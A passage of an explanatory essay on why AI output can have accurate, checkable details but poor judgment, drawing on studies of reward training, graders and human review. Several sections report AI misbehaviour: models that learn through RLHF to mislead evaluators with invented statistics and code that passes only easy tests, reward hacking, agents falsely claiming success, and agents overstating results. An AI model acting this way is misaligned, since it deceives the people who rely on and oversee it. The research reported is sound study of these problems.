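Deciding whether the 13 meaningful solutions were new required another judgment. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, reports that five appeared to be new and that the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, and a different AI system translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Some of the problems turned out to have been solved before, including number 397, which had appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

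Lean can't detect either kind of mistake. It checks that a proof establishes the statement written at the top of the file, so a person has to check that the statement matches the question. Programmers can write "sorry" in Lean to mark a step they haven't proved yet. *From Solvers to Research* describes an AI system that formalized seven theorems related to four Erdős problems without using "sorry." A reader can confirm that the word is absent with a text search, as Ms. Ortiz can confirm a quotation, but deciding whether the seven statements are the right ones takes someone who knows the subject.

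The DeepMind results date from late 2025, so they are weak evidence of how hard a problem AI can solve now. AI has since settled famous conjectures. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's planar unit-distance conjecture in 2026. A stronger model could prove more theorems and still misread a vague question. But specialists in mathematics have a useful warning sign, because a half-page solution to a problem that has been open for decades is a reason to reread the problem. Lawyers may not have this sign, since bad legal advice can look as difficult as good legal advice.

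### A consulting report with new footnotes

In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the system that automatically penalizes people on welfare who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. One was a book attributed to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

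That October, the Associated Press reported that Rudge had found up to 20 errors. Deloitte removed the false references and the quotation, disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, and agreed to refund part of its fee. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Nobody graded the recommendations, so this case has no measured gap. The only available counts are up to 20 errors in the checkable part and no changes to the rest. The department's statement could mean that the recommendations never depended on the false sources, because Deloitte had also examined the system itself. It could also mean that Deloitte fixed the footnotes without reconsidering what they were supposed to support, as the lawyers in *Leiske* did when they deleted quotation marks.

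Rudge gave one reason to suspect the second. He told the *Guardian* that the new version sometimes replaced a single false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim hadn't come from any particular source. That is a fair inference, but the claims could still be true, because a consultant could know something from experience and look for a source later.

The case is also weak evidence about AI's judgment, since consultants were responsible for the report and outsiders can't tell which conclusions, if any, came from the software. It is better evidence about how institutions correct a document. An outsider could show in an afternoon that the sources didn't exist, and Deloitte had to respond, but someone would have had to review the welfare system again to show that a recommendation was bad.

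### True numbers and wrong findings

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether AI can do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each had one attempt, without help, at each of 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account.

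*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch graded AI models' work against lists of criteria based on what it expects of employees. A score of 100% means the work is good enough to automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. The models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to replacing the staff. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions if it had come from a person.

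One of the mistakes is a particularly clear example of a wrong conclusion drawn from an accurate fact. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce. In 22% of the runs, the models hit the limit and returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Recounting the runs would only confirm the 22% figure. To find the error, a reader would have to check the limit and realize that it had caused the failures.

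Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Most benchmarks use questions that a grader can mark quickly, so this is a direct example of two models performing equally on checkable work but unequally on work that takes judgment. The evidence is limited because there were few tasks and one organization both set the standard and graded against it.

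On the research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A report can have all these faults without containing a false sentence. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own report may not reveal these faults.

Mollick had a similar impression after using Fable 5.2 before its release (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). Mollick considers the model close to a human expert at most intellectual work on a computer, but with gaps that are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and are therefore harder to describe. This is one user's opinion of one model. If it is right, readers who look for simple errors will find fewer of them and will have no quick way to find the errors that remain.

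### Citations and insight, scored separately

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2025) scored citations separately, which neither of Epoch's rounds did. It tested AI products that search the web and write long reports, using 100 research tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. A language model checked whether the cited pages supported the statements attached to them. Separately, a language model rated each report's insight against a reference report, where a score of 50 would mean that the two were equally insightful.

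| Product | Citations that support the statement | Supported citations per report | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 31 | 39.4 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 84% | 8 | 35.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81% | 111 | 48.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 41 | 45.3 |

The two products with the most accurate citations had the lowest scores for insight. A reader who checked a sample of citations from each product and picked the most accurate would have chosen Perplexity and got weaker analysis than Gemini or OpenAI offered.

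This may be because a product that stays close to its sources seldom misstates them, but may add little of its own. One that combines sources has more chances to make claims that none of them supports. But four products are too few to establish a pattern, and all of them have changed since 2025. The grader was also a Gemini model, which may have favored Google's product, and language models can rate confident writing as insightful even when it isn't.

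Because the comparison is between products, it can't show whether the reports with better citations within one product also have better analysis, which is what a reader with a single report needs to know.

### Where the judgment was good

Medicine provides the strongest evidence against assuming that AI is good at facts and bad at judgment. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, deciding which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming a disease. Those decisions depend largely on judging which facts are important, the kind of judgment that may be missing from Ms. Ortiz's memo.

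On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%, which narrowed its lead from 47 percentage points to 33. The physicians were generalists, who in practice could have referred a difficult patient to a specialist. The patients were also simulated, and a simulated patient doesn't forget symptoms or refuse a test.

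The study scored the final diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether the system reasoned well in the same cases where it got the details right. It also doesn't show that a doctor or patient could recognize a good diagnosis. The physicians in the earlier trial did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors, and a more accurate system would give them less reason to look for errors.

Other fields have examples too. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, although choosing a clear chart arguably takes judgment. Epoch now partly automates that work. But the same model put too much information into a more ambitious graphic, even after being given many examples of Epoch's style. In the November round, two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor would,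 but did not meet the standard for employees.

In software, test scores and maintainers' approval both rose between 2024 and 2025. METR estimated that approval rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but called this weak evidence, and the difference wasn't statistically significant when the analysis included only the best model of each period. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. GPT-5, released between the two, had substantially worse code quality than Anthropic's models. Judgment can therefore improve along with test scores, but models with similar scores won't necessarily write equally good code.

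### How the mistakes come to light

These fields differ in who discovers a bad judgment and how long it takes.

| Field | What exposes an error in the checkable part | What exposes an error of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A test | A maintainer's review, or trouble when someone next changes the code |
| Mathematics | Lean or a careful referee | A specialist who knows what the question meant and what others have proved |
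| Consulting | Anyone who looks for the source | A second review, if the client pays for one |
| Research | Repeating the calculation | A colleague who examines how the experiment was set up, or a later experiment |
| Diagnosis | The patient's records and test results | A later test, or how the patient responds to treatment |

Maintainers have a strong reason to look beyond the tests, because they will have to keep the code working. A doctor may see the patient again, and a wrong diagnosis often becomes obvious, though sometimes too late to help. These outcomes, like the eclipses in Goldman's example, let people build a record of who was right.

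Consulting has no equivalent way to check advice by its results. If the Australian government follows Deloitte's recommendations and the welfare system improves, it might have improved anyway. If the system gets worse, other advice might have led to an even worse result. Much like a motorist who can't tell whether a repair was necessary, the client can't tell whether the advice was good. Research falls in between, since other people can repeat an important experiment but rarely repeat a minor one.

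Some research questions have a measurable outcome. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a language-model training technique as useful as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. According to the subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise." Anyone with the measurements could reject that claim without judging the agents' reasoning. Readers of an ordinary research report seldom have a measurement like that to check its conclusions against.

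The gaps can't be ranked by size across fields, because the graders measured different things. Maintainers decided whether to accept code, mathematicians decided whether a proof answered the intended question, and Epoch counted how many criteria a piece of work met. Researchers also tend to measure judgment where experts can grade it at a reasonable cost. A field with no figures, such as consulting, could have a smaller gap than software or a much larger one.

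## Can reward training widen the gap?

The cost of grading also affects how developers train AI models. A developer can have software check the citations in a million memos, but can't hire a specialist in commercial leases to read them all. If training mostly rewards what is cheap to check, citations may improve while judgment stays the same or gets worse.

### From preferences to a score

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use *reinforcement learning* to make its answers more useful. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. People can't score enough answers for this, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they compare a limited number of answers in pairs, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate their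 choices.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which researchers also used to analyze votes for answers with citations. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's actual choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

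*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to use the scores. The algorithm takes a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Answers with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely. Scores matter only in comparison with others in the group. If the group has two answers, the higher-scoring one gets the same result whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10.

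### How a blind spot reaches the model

Suppose that raters compare legal memos two at a time, looking up every citation but never reading the cases. In this invented example, when only one memo has accurate citations, they choose it 90% of the time. When the memos differ only in how sound the advice is, they choose the sounder one half the time.

To match these choices, the reward model must add ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, for clean citations and ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, for sound advice. It then scores two new memos for Ms. Ortiz. One has perfect citations but bad advice to withhold the rent. The other has a wrong page number but includes a warning that *Delgado* was about an apartment. The first scores 2.2 points higher, so training makes memos like it more common.

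More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would lead to the same scores. Raters with some sense of the law might choose the sounder advice 60% of the time. The reward model would then add 0.4 points for sounder advice, less than a fifth of what it adds for clean citations.

If sound advice earns no reward, training doesn't push the advice in either direction, so the gap would widen only because the citations improved. The advice could improve too if the model learned to get citations right by reading the cases more closely. Closer reading would then be the shared cause that the earlier condition requires.

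Reward training makes advice worse if raters like something that tends to accompany bad advice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in 2023 that people overlook errors in answers with an assertive tone. A memo with the caveat that *Delgado* may not cover shops sounds less confident than one without it, so raters who reward confidence could penalize the better advice.

### Verifiable rewards and rubrics

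In some subjects, a program can replace the reward model. A *verifiable reward* is typically 1 if an answer passes a definite test and 0 if it fails. For a math problem, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. For code, it runs tests. For a legal memo, it could confirm that each case exists and that each quotation matches the court's opinion, but not that the advice is good.

Rubrics extend this approach to questions without a single right answer. A grader, usually another language model, checks the answer against each criterion on a list, and the reward is the share of criteria met. In an example from Jayalath and colleagues about mild high blood pressure, the answer should acknowledge the patient's symptoms, suggest changes in diet and exercise, recommend seeing a healthcare provider, avoid a definitive diagnosis and use an appropriate tone. An answer that meets four of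 these five criteria scores 0.8.

They argue that a model can answer narrow questions like these more consistently than it can decide whether an answer is good, and that such questions reward content over style. But a grader could approve all five items without knowing whether the advice suited this patient.

Suppose a rubric for legal memos has ten equally weighted criteria, eight that can be checked by looking up a fact or citation and two that assess judgment. A memo that meets only those eight and reaches the wrong conclusion scores 0.8, while a memo with sound judgment that fails three of the eight scores 0.7. Training on these scores would favor the memo with the wrong conclusion.

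The obvious remedy is to give the judgment criteria more weight. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the score that allows this. It is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total positive weight. Criteria for harmful behavior can have negative weights.

Weights help only if the grader can recognize sound judgment. The table compares a perfect grader with one that approves sound judgment 80% of the time and unsound judgment 60% of the time. Each lookup criterion has a weight of 1, and the unreliable grader's scores are averages.

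| Weight of each judgment criterion | Perfect grader: bad advice | Perfect grader: good advice | Unreliable grader: bad advice | Unreliable grader: good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

With a perfect grader, the good advice scores higher once each judgment criterion has a weight above 1.5. With the unreliable grader, the weight must be above 7.5, and at weights that high one mistaken verdict can change the score by a third. A grader that approved sound and unsound judgment equally often would favor the bad advice at any weight.

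The problem could also shrink as training proceeds. Once every memo passes all eight lookups, only the two judgment criteria affect which memos score above average. Training would then reward only sound advice if the grader applies those two criteria well, but otherwise it would reward whatever leads the grader to approve them.

### Bonuses for the measurable task

Economists have studied the same problem with employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. If the worker cares only about total effort, any bonus for the measured task gives the worker a reason to spend all their time on it. If the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker would do a reasonable amount of both for a fixed wage, the best contract has no bonus. One of their examples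 is paying teachers according to test scores, which could lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

A language model doesn't get tired, but it can run only so many searches before it has to write, and its answer has limited space. If searches or space are scarce, rewarding citations could leave less room for a later case about shop leases. The tasks don't always compete, though. A lookup tool can fix citations without taking anything away from the advice, and when checking a quotation means reading the opinion, rewarding accurate quotations can improve the advice too.

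Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A developer could similarly leave citations to a lookup tool and train the model only on its advice. That might well produce better memos, but accurate citations would then be very weak evidence that the advice is good.

### Training that fooled the reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reward training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two small models from 2023. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and defending its choice. The other wrote programs. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could check people's judgments of the models' output against them before and after training.

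Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether the output came from the model before or after training.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments by people with no time limit and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

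| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had flipped a coin.

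The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, and the incorrect ones could pass all of a student's three to five tests, while incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58%, yet only the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests.

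On the questions, both models invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes argued for one option and ended up supporting the other.

The reward was mainly at fault. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. The programming result most closely resembles the problem with legal memos, because it shows what can happen when training rewards a model only for passing the easiest checks and reviewers rely on similar checks.

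The experiment is too old to measure any current model. It used models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and only ten people judged the programs. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The experiment shows that training can hide mistakes from people in a hurry, but because both tasks had definite answers, it doesn't show how training affects advice on which experts disagree.

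### Random mistakes and persistent ones

More recent experiments suggest that training can tolerate a surprising number of grading errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write short programs. They reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups of answers, counting passing programs as failures and failing ones as passes.

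When trained without any errors, the model scored 0.890 on problems it hadn't trained on, up from 0.487 before training. It scored within about 1 percentage point of that with errors in up to 20% of groups, and within about 2 with errors in 30%. It did substantially worse at 40%. There were only 90 test problems and a few training runs at each level, so the real drops in score could be somewhat larger.

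The model can still learn from such bad grading because random errors partly cancel out. If a share *p* of the groups have reversed results, the average push on the model is 1 − 2*p* times what it would be with correct grading. If 30% are reversed, the push is 40% as strong but still in the right direction. At 50% it disappears, and above 50% it reverses.

The researchers note that they drew new errors each time, so the experiment doesn't represent a grader with a persistent blind spot. Raters who never read the cases judge the advice no better than chance, so their *p* for advice is always 50%. Raters who find confident bad advice more convincing have a *p* above 50%, and training on their choices would make the advice worse. The formula applies strictly only when a whole group's results are reversed, but the distinction between random and persistent errors applies more widely.

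They also replaced the tests with AI graders, whose errors are less random. A model trained with a 30-billion-parameter grader scored 0.871 at its best, compared with 0.900 for one trained with accurate tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the best score was only 0.704. Each figure comes from a single run.

The second paper, by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, is closer to the legal memo because it used rubrics for medical, legal and financial questions. The researchers trained small models with a range of AI graders, then had three stronger models from different companies score the results. An open grader, Gemma 4 26B, came within an average of 1 point of the best grader they tried and achieved 95% of the available improvement. It cost about 45 cents per thousand medical tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three stronger models.

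Agreement with the stronger models did not reliably predict which grader would train the best model. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with them about equally well. Training with Gemma worked, but training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than before. The paper doesn't establish why. The two graders may have made different kinds of mistakes, which a single measure of agreement can't show.

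These results are encouraging for training models cheaply on professional work. But the final scores came from AI graders using the same kind of rubric as in training, so a model that met the criteria but gave bad advice could have done well in both training and evaluation. Two human experts checked 50 of Opus's medical verdicts and found no errors. That supports Opus's verdicts on individual criteria, but doesn't show whether the criteria covered everything that mattered.

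### Good and bad rubrics

A rubric can improve a grader's judgment or ruin it. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) asked AI graders to choose between pairs of answers in which the worse one had the more attractive style. The graders worked first without a rubric, then with rubrics written by another copy of the same underlying model. GPT-5 rated the rubrics' quality.

| Rubric | Qwen3-8B chose correctly | Tulu3-8B chose correctly |
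|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Chosen at random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| High quality | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Low quality | 49.3% | 39.6% |

The graders were much less likely to be swayed by style when they had a good rubric, but they did worse with a bad rubric than with none. The comparison exaggerates how much a good rubric helps in practice, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the better answer from the worse one. A developer writing a rubric for new questions wouldn't know which answer was better.

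Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a grader to decide whether a rubric was misleading and to ignore it if so. With Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy on the full set of questions from 81.3% to 87.8%. So a grader can learn some resistance to bad criteria, at least when its training includes answers that people have ranked.

A model can also learn to exploit the reward. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For rewards that combine several goals, Verma's remedy is to make the other points depend on a correct answer. Under the ten-item rubric, a memo with eight perfect lookups and a wrong conclusion would then score close to zero instead of 0.8. But Verma's experiments used answers that a program could check. For the remedy to work on a legal memo, a grader would have to recognize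 that the conclusion was wrong.

### Can AI graders judge what they can't look up?

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI graders on a question with a definite answer, whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer or phone. The graders could see the agent's actions, its screenshots and its own account of what it was doing. People had labeled 57% of the 1,019 attempts as failures.

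The graders' most common mistake was to accept a failed attempt that the agent had declared a success. They relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. On 284 especially hard attempts, the best grader was right less than 70% of the time, and average accuracy was 52%. Human labelers had initially disagreed on most of these attempts, so they were hard for people too. The researchers then trained their own graders to resist false claims of success, and these came close to the accuracy of the best commercial models at a small fraction of the cost.

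A grader that accepts an agent's claim when a screenshot contradicts it seems unlikely to detect that a well-written memo omits a later case. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wants something else. This is one commentator's impression, not evidence of how OpenAI trained the model.

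*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI graders can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a judgment that nobody can look up. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers' ratings matched that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than guessing.

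Luck alone could explain Fable 5's score of 60%. If 19 models each guessed independently, the chance of at least one doing that well would be between a third and a half. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

Those figures imply that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is far worse than guessing. In these pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models all had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but the models still gave this too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. Whether a proposal addresses the question is easier to assess than whether the research is worth doing, and the models seem to have judged the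 easier thing instead, as a tired lawyer might do with citations.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance, because people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web. The researchers did spend about ten minutes on each proposal, six reading alone and four in discussion. More time might have changed some of their preferences, and the test measures agreement with those preferences, not whether the research would have succeeded.

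The researchers' first impressions would have made poor training data, because before discussion they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Two people would agree about that often if each independently recognized the better proposal 62% of the time, so the 60% in the earlier example of legal raters may not be too pessimistic. After discussion, confident researchers agreed 68% of the time, which would correspond to each recognizing the better proposal 80% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that would raise the reward for good judgment from about 0.5 to 1.4. Training on judgment may therefore depend on paying people to think longer about fewer examples.

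### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers wouldn't need to reward judgment directly if learning to solve math and coding problems also improved a model's judgment. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compared 11 models' scores on a standard coding test with how well they chose between two options partway through a long task. Models that were better at one tended to be better at the other, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero (0.04) to very strong (0.89). For engineering tasks alone, it could be negative. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth at coding and second at choosing, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth at coding and tenth at choosing.

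The results on research proposals suggest a weaker connection. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the proposals with near-chance accuracy, although both were among the best models at carrying out long tasks. Similarly, in Hong's tests, the two models at the top of Epoch's benchmark index fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Training on easily judged qualities would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. The human ideas also had an advantage on expected success because they had turned into finished papers.

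None of these comparisons shows how training on checkable tasks affects judgment, because the models also differ in size, data and much else. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) varied the training itself. They rewarded a model both for correct math and for qualities that take judgment to assess, such as being helpful or keeping a student engaged, with a separate output layer for each goal. The model improved on several goals at once, with limited interference between them. So rewarding what a program can check doesn't have to weaken those other qualities, as long as the training rewards them too. The scores for those qualities again came from models that imitate human ratings, so they would miss anything the raters tend to miss.

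## What helps people judge the parts that cannot be looked up?

Better training may eventually improve a model's judgment, but readers still have to decide how to use the answers they get now. Researchers have tested many ways to help them, mostly on questions with known answers, because they need an answer key to score people's decisions. In a few experiments, researchers plant errors of judgment, such as an illogical inference, in work that has no single right version. These experiments more closely resemble Ms. Ortiz's problem, although researchers tend to plant errors that they can all agree are errors.

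### Working back from the conclusion

A reader can start with a memo's advice and ask what would have to be true for it to be good, instead of checking the memo line by line. The advice in Ms. Ortiz's memo is to withhold the full rent from June, which is good advice only if at least six things are true.

| What the advice depends on | Where she could check it | What the memo tells her |
|---|---|---|
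| The landlord has to repair the roof | Her lease | Nothing |
| The lease lets her stop paying over repairs | Her lease | Nothing |
| *Delgado* covers shops | The opinion, then later cases | Nothing |
| Her letter in March counts as a proper request | The letter and the opinion | She wrote and had no reply |
| She may withhold all the rent, not just some | The opinion | She should withhold it all |
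| She could cope if a judge disagreed | Her accounts, and the penalty for not paying | Nothing |

Suppose she reads *Delgado* and her lease in full. The opinion repeatedly refers to "a family's home," and the tenant in that case had withheld only half the rent. The lease makes Ms. Ortiz responsible for the roof. Every citation in the memo is accurate, but she can now see that the advice is bad. The lease is the strongest evidence against the advice, and checking citations would not have led her to it because the memo never cites it.

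The opinion might take her 25 minutes and the lease another 15. She could still miss a later case about shop leases, but she would know to search for one.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something like the first step, identifying what a piece of work assumes. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as reorganizing the minutes of a city council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving feedback, some participants had to name an assumption behind one step. Others had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

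People who named an assumption accepted flawed work least often. The difference was significant compared with people who answered the "what if" question, but not compared with the control group. In the paper's adjusted analysis, naming assumptions made people's feedback less accurate than the control group's, the opposite of the raw result, so the evidence for the method is weak. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful although it worked worse, so people's own sense of what helps them may be a poor guide.

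### Writing down a reason

The clearest success in helping people spot errors of judgment comes from a university data science course. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students drafted a proposal for analyzing educational data, then each received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The other four recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. Students could look up the references and find they were fictitious, but recognizing the other three flaws takes judgment.

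Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, compared with 41% for students who also had to write a brief reason. The students who wrote reasons accepted more of the sound suggestions, 86% compared with 81%, so writing reasons didn't simply make students more negative.

Asking students to decide on each suggestion separately made little difference unless they also had to give reasons. About 31% of those who decided without giving reasons accepted all eight suggestions, almost the same share as in a group that could accept everything with one click. Among those who gave reasons, 16% accepted all eight.

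Many of the students' reasons were thin. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable." Of those who rejected the made-up theory, only 14 mentioned that something was factually wrong with it. More objected that it didn't fit their argument, and most of those gave no other reason. A lawyer who looks up every case but never asks whether it applies makes the opposite mistake.

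The method takes little time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the typical student took about five minutes to decide on eight suggestions with reasons and two minutes without. The extra time might explain the benefit, or the request for reasons might have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see, and the experiment didn't measure whether their proposals improved. Tao and colleagues also suspect that writing reasons mostly helps people who already know the subject. Ms. Ortiz, for example, could write "the court said tenants may do this" and feel that she had examined the advice.

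### Deciding before you see the answer

If an AI's answer shapes how you think about a question, it may help to think about the question before seeing the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt quick decisions and push people to reason. Participants had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals. A simulated AI, which recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements. Some people had to decide before seeing its suggestion and could then change their answer. Some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

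The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a forcing function | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. Even with forcing functions, people did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Over all the meals, forcing functions made almost no difference to how well people did, presumably because they also led people to reject some good suggestions. The three designs worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting half a minute.

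People who form their own opinion first may still not know when to abandon it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated quantities before seeing a chatbot's advice, which was wrong half the time. On the logic questions, they were right 36% of the time before the advice and 46% after it. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the chatbot's, they would have scored 62%.

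Both experiments used questions with known answers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small case that required judgment instead. Four reviewers for a machine learning conference had rated a paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four other people who worked from one AI-written critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. They may have agreed more closely because the critique was good, or because it limited the issues they considered. One case can't show which explanation is right, but the four ratings weren't independent opinions.

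Ms. Ortiz doesn't know enough law to decide whether *Delgado* applies before she reads the memo. But she could first list what she would want an adviser to consider, such as her lease and the risk of losing the bakery. Because the chatbot hadn't influenced her list, she could use it to notice that the memo mentions neither.

### Asking for the other side

She could also ask the chatbot for the landlord's strongest argument. If the chatbot names a later decision about shop leases, she can look it up, so she may be able to check by reading what she would otherwise have to judge for herself.

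A chatbot will almost always find something to object to. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested five models on claims with known flaws. A researcher read 100 of their reviews and found that all of them raised objections, with 44 identifying the actual flaw and 56 raising other concerns. The sample covered several ways of presenting the claims, so 44% isn't a general success rate. Still, the result means you can learn very little just from the fact that a chatbot objected.

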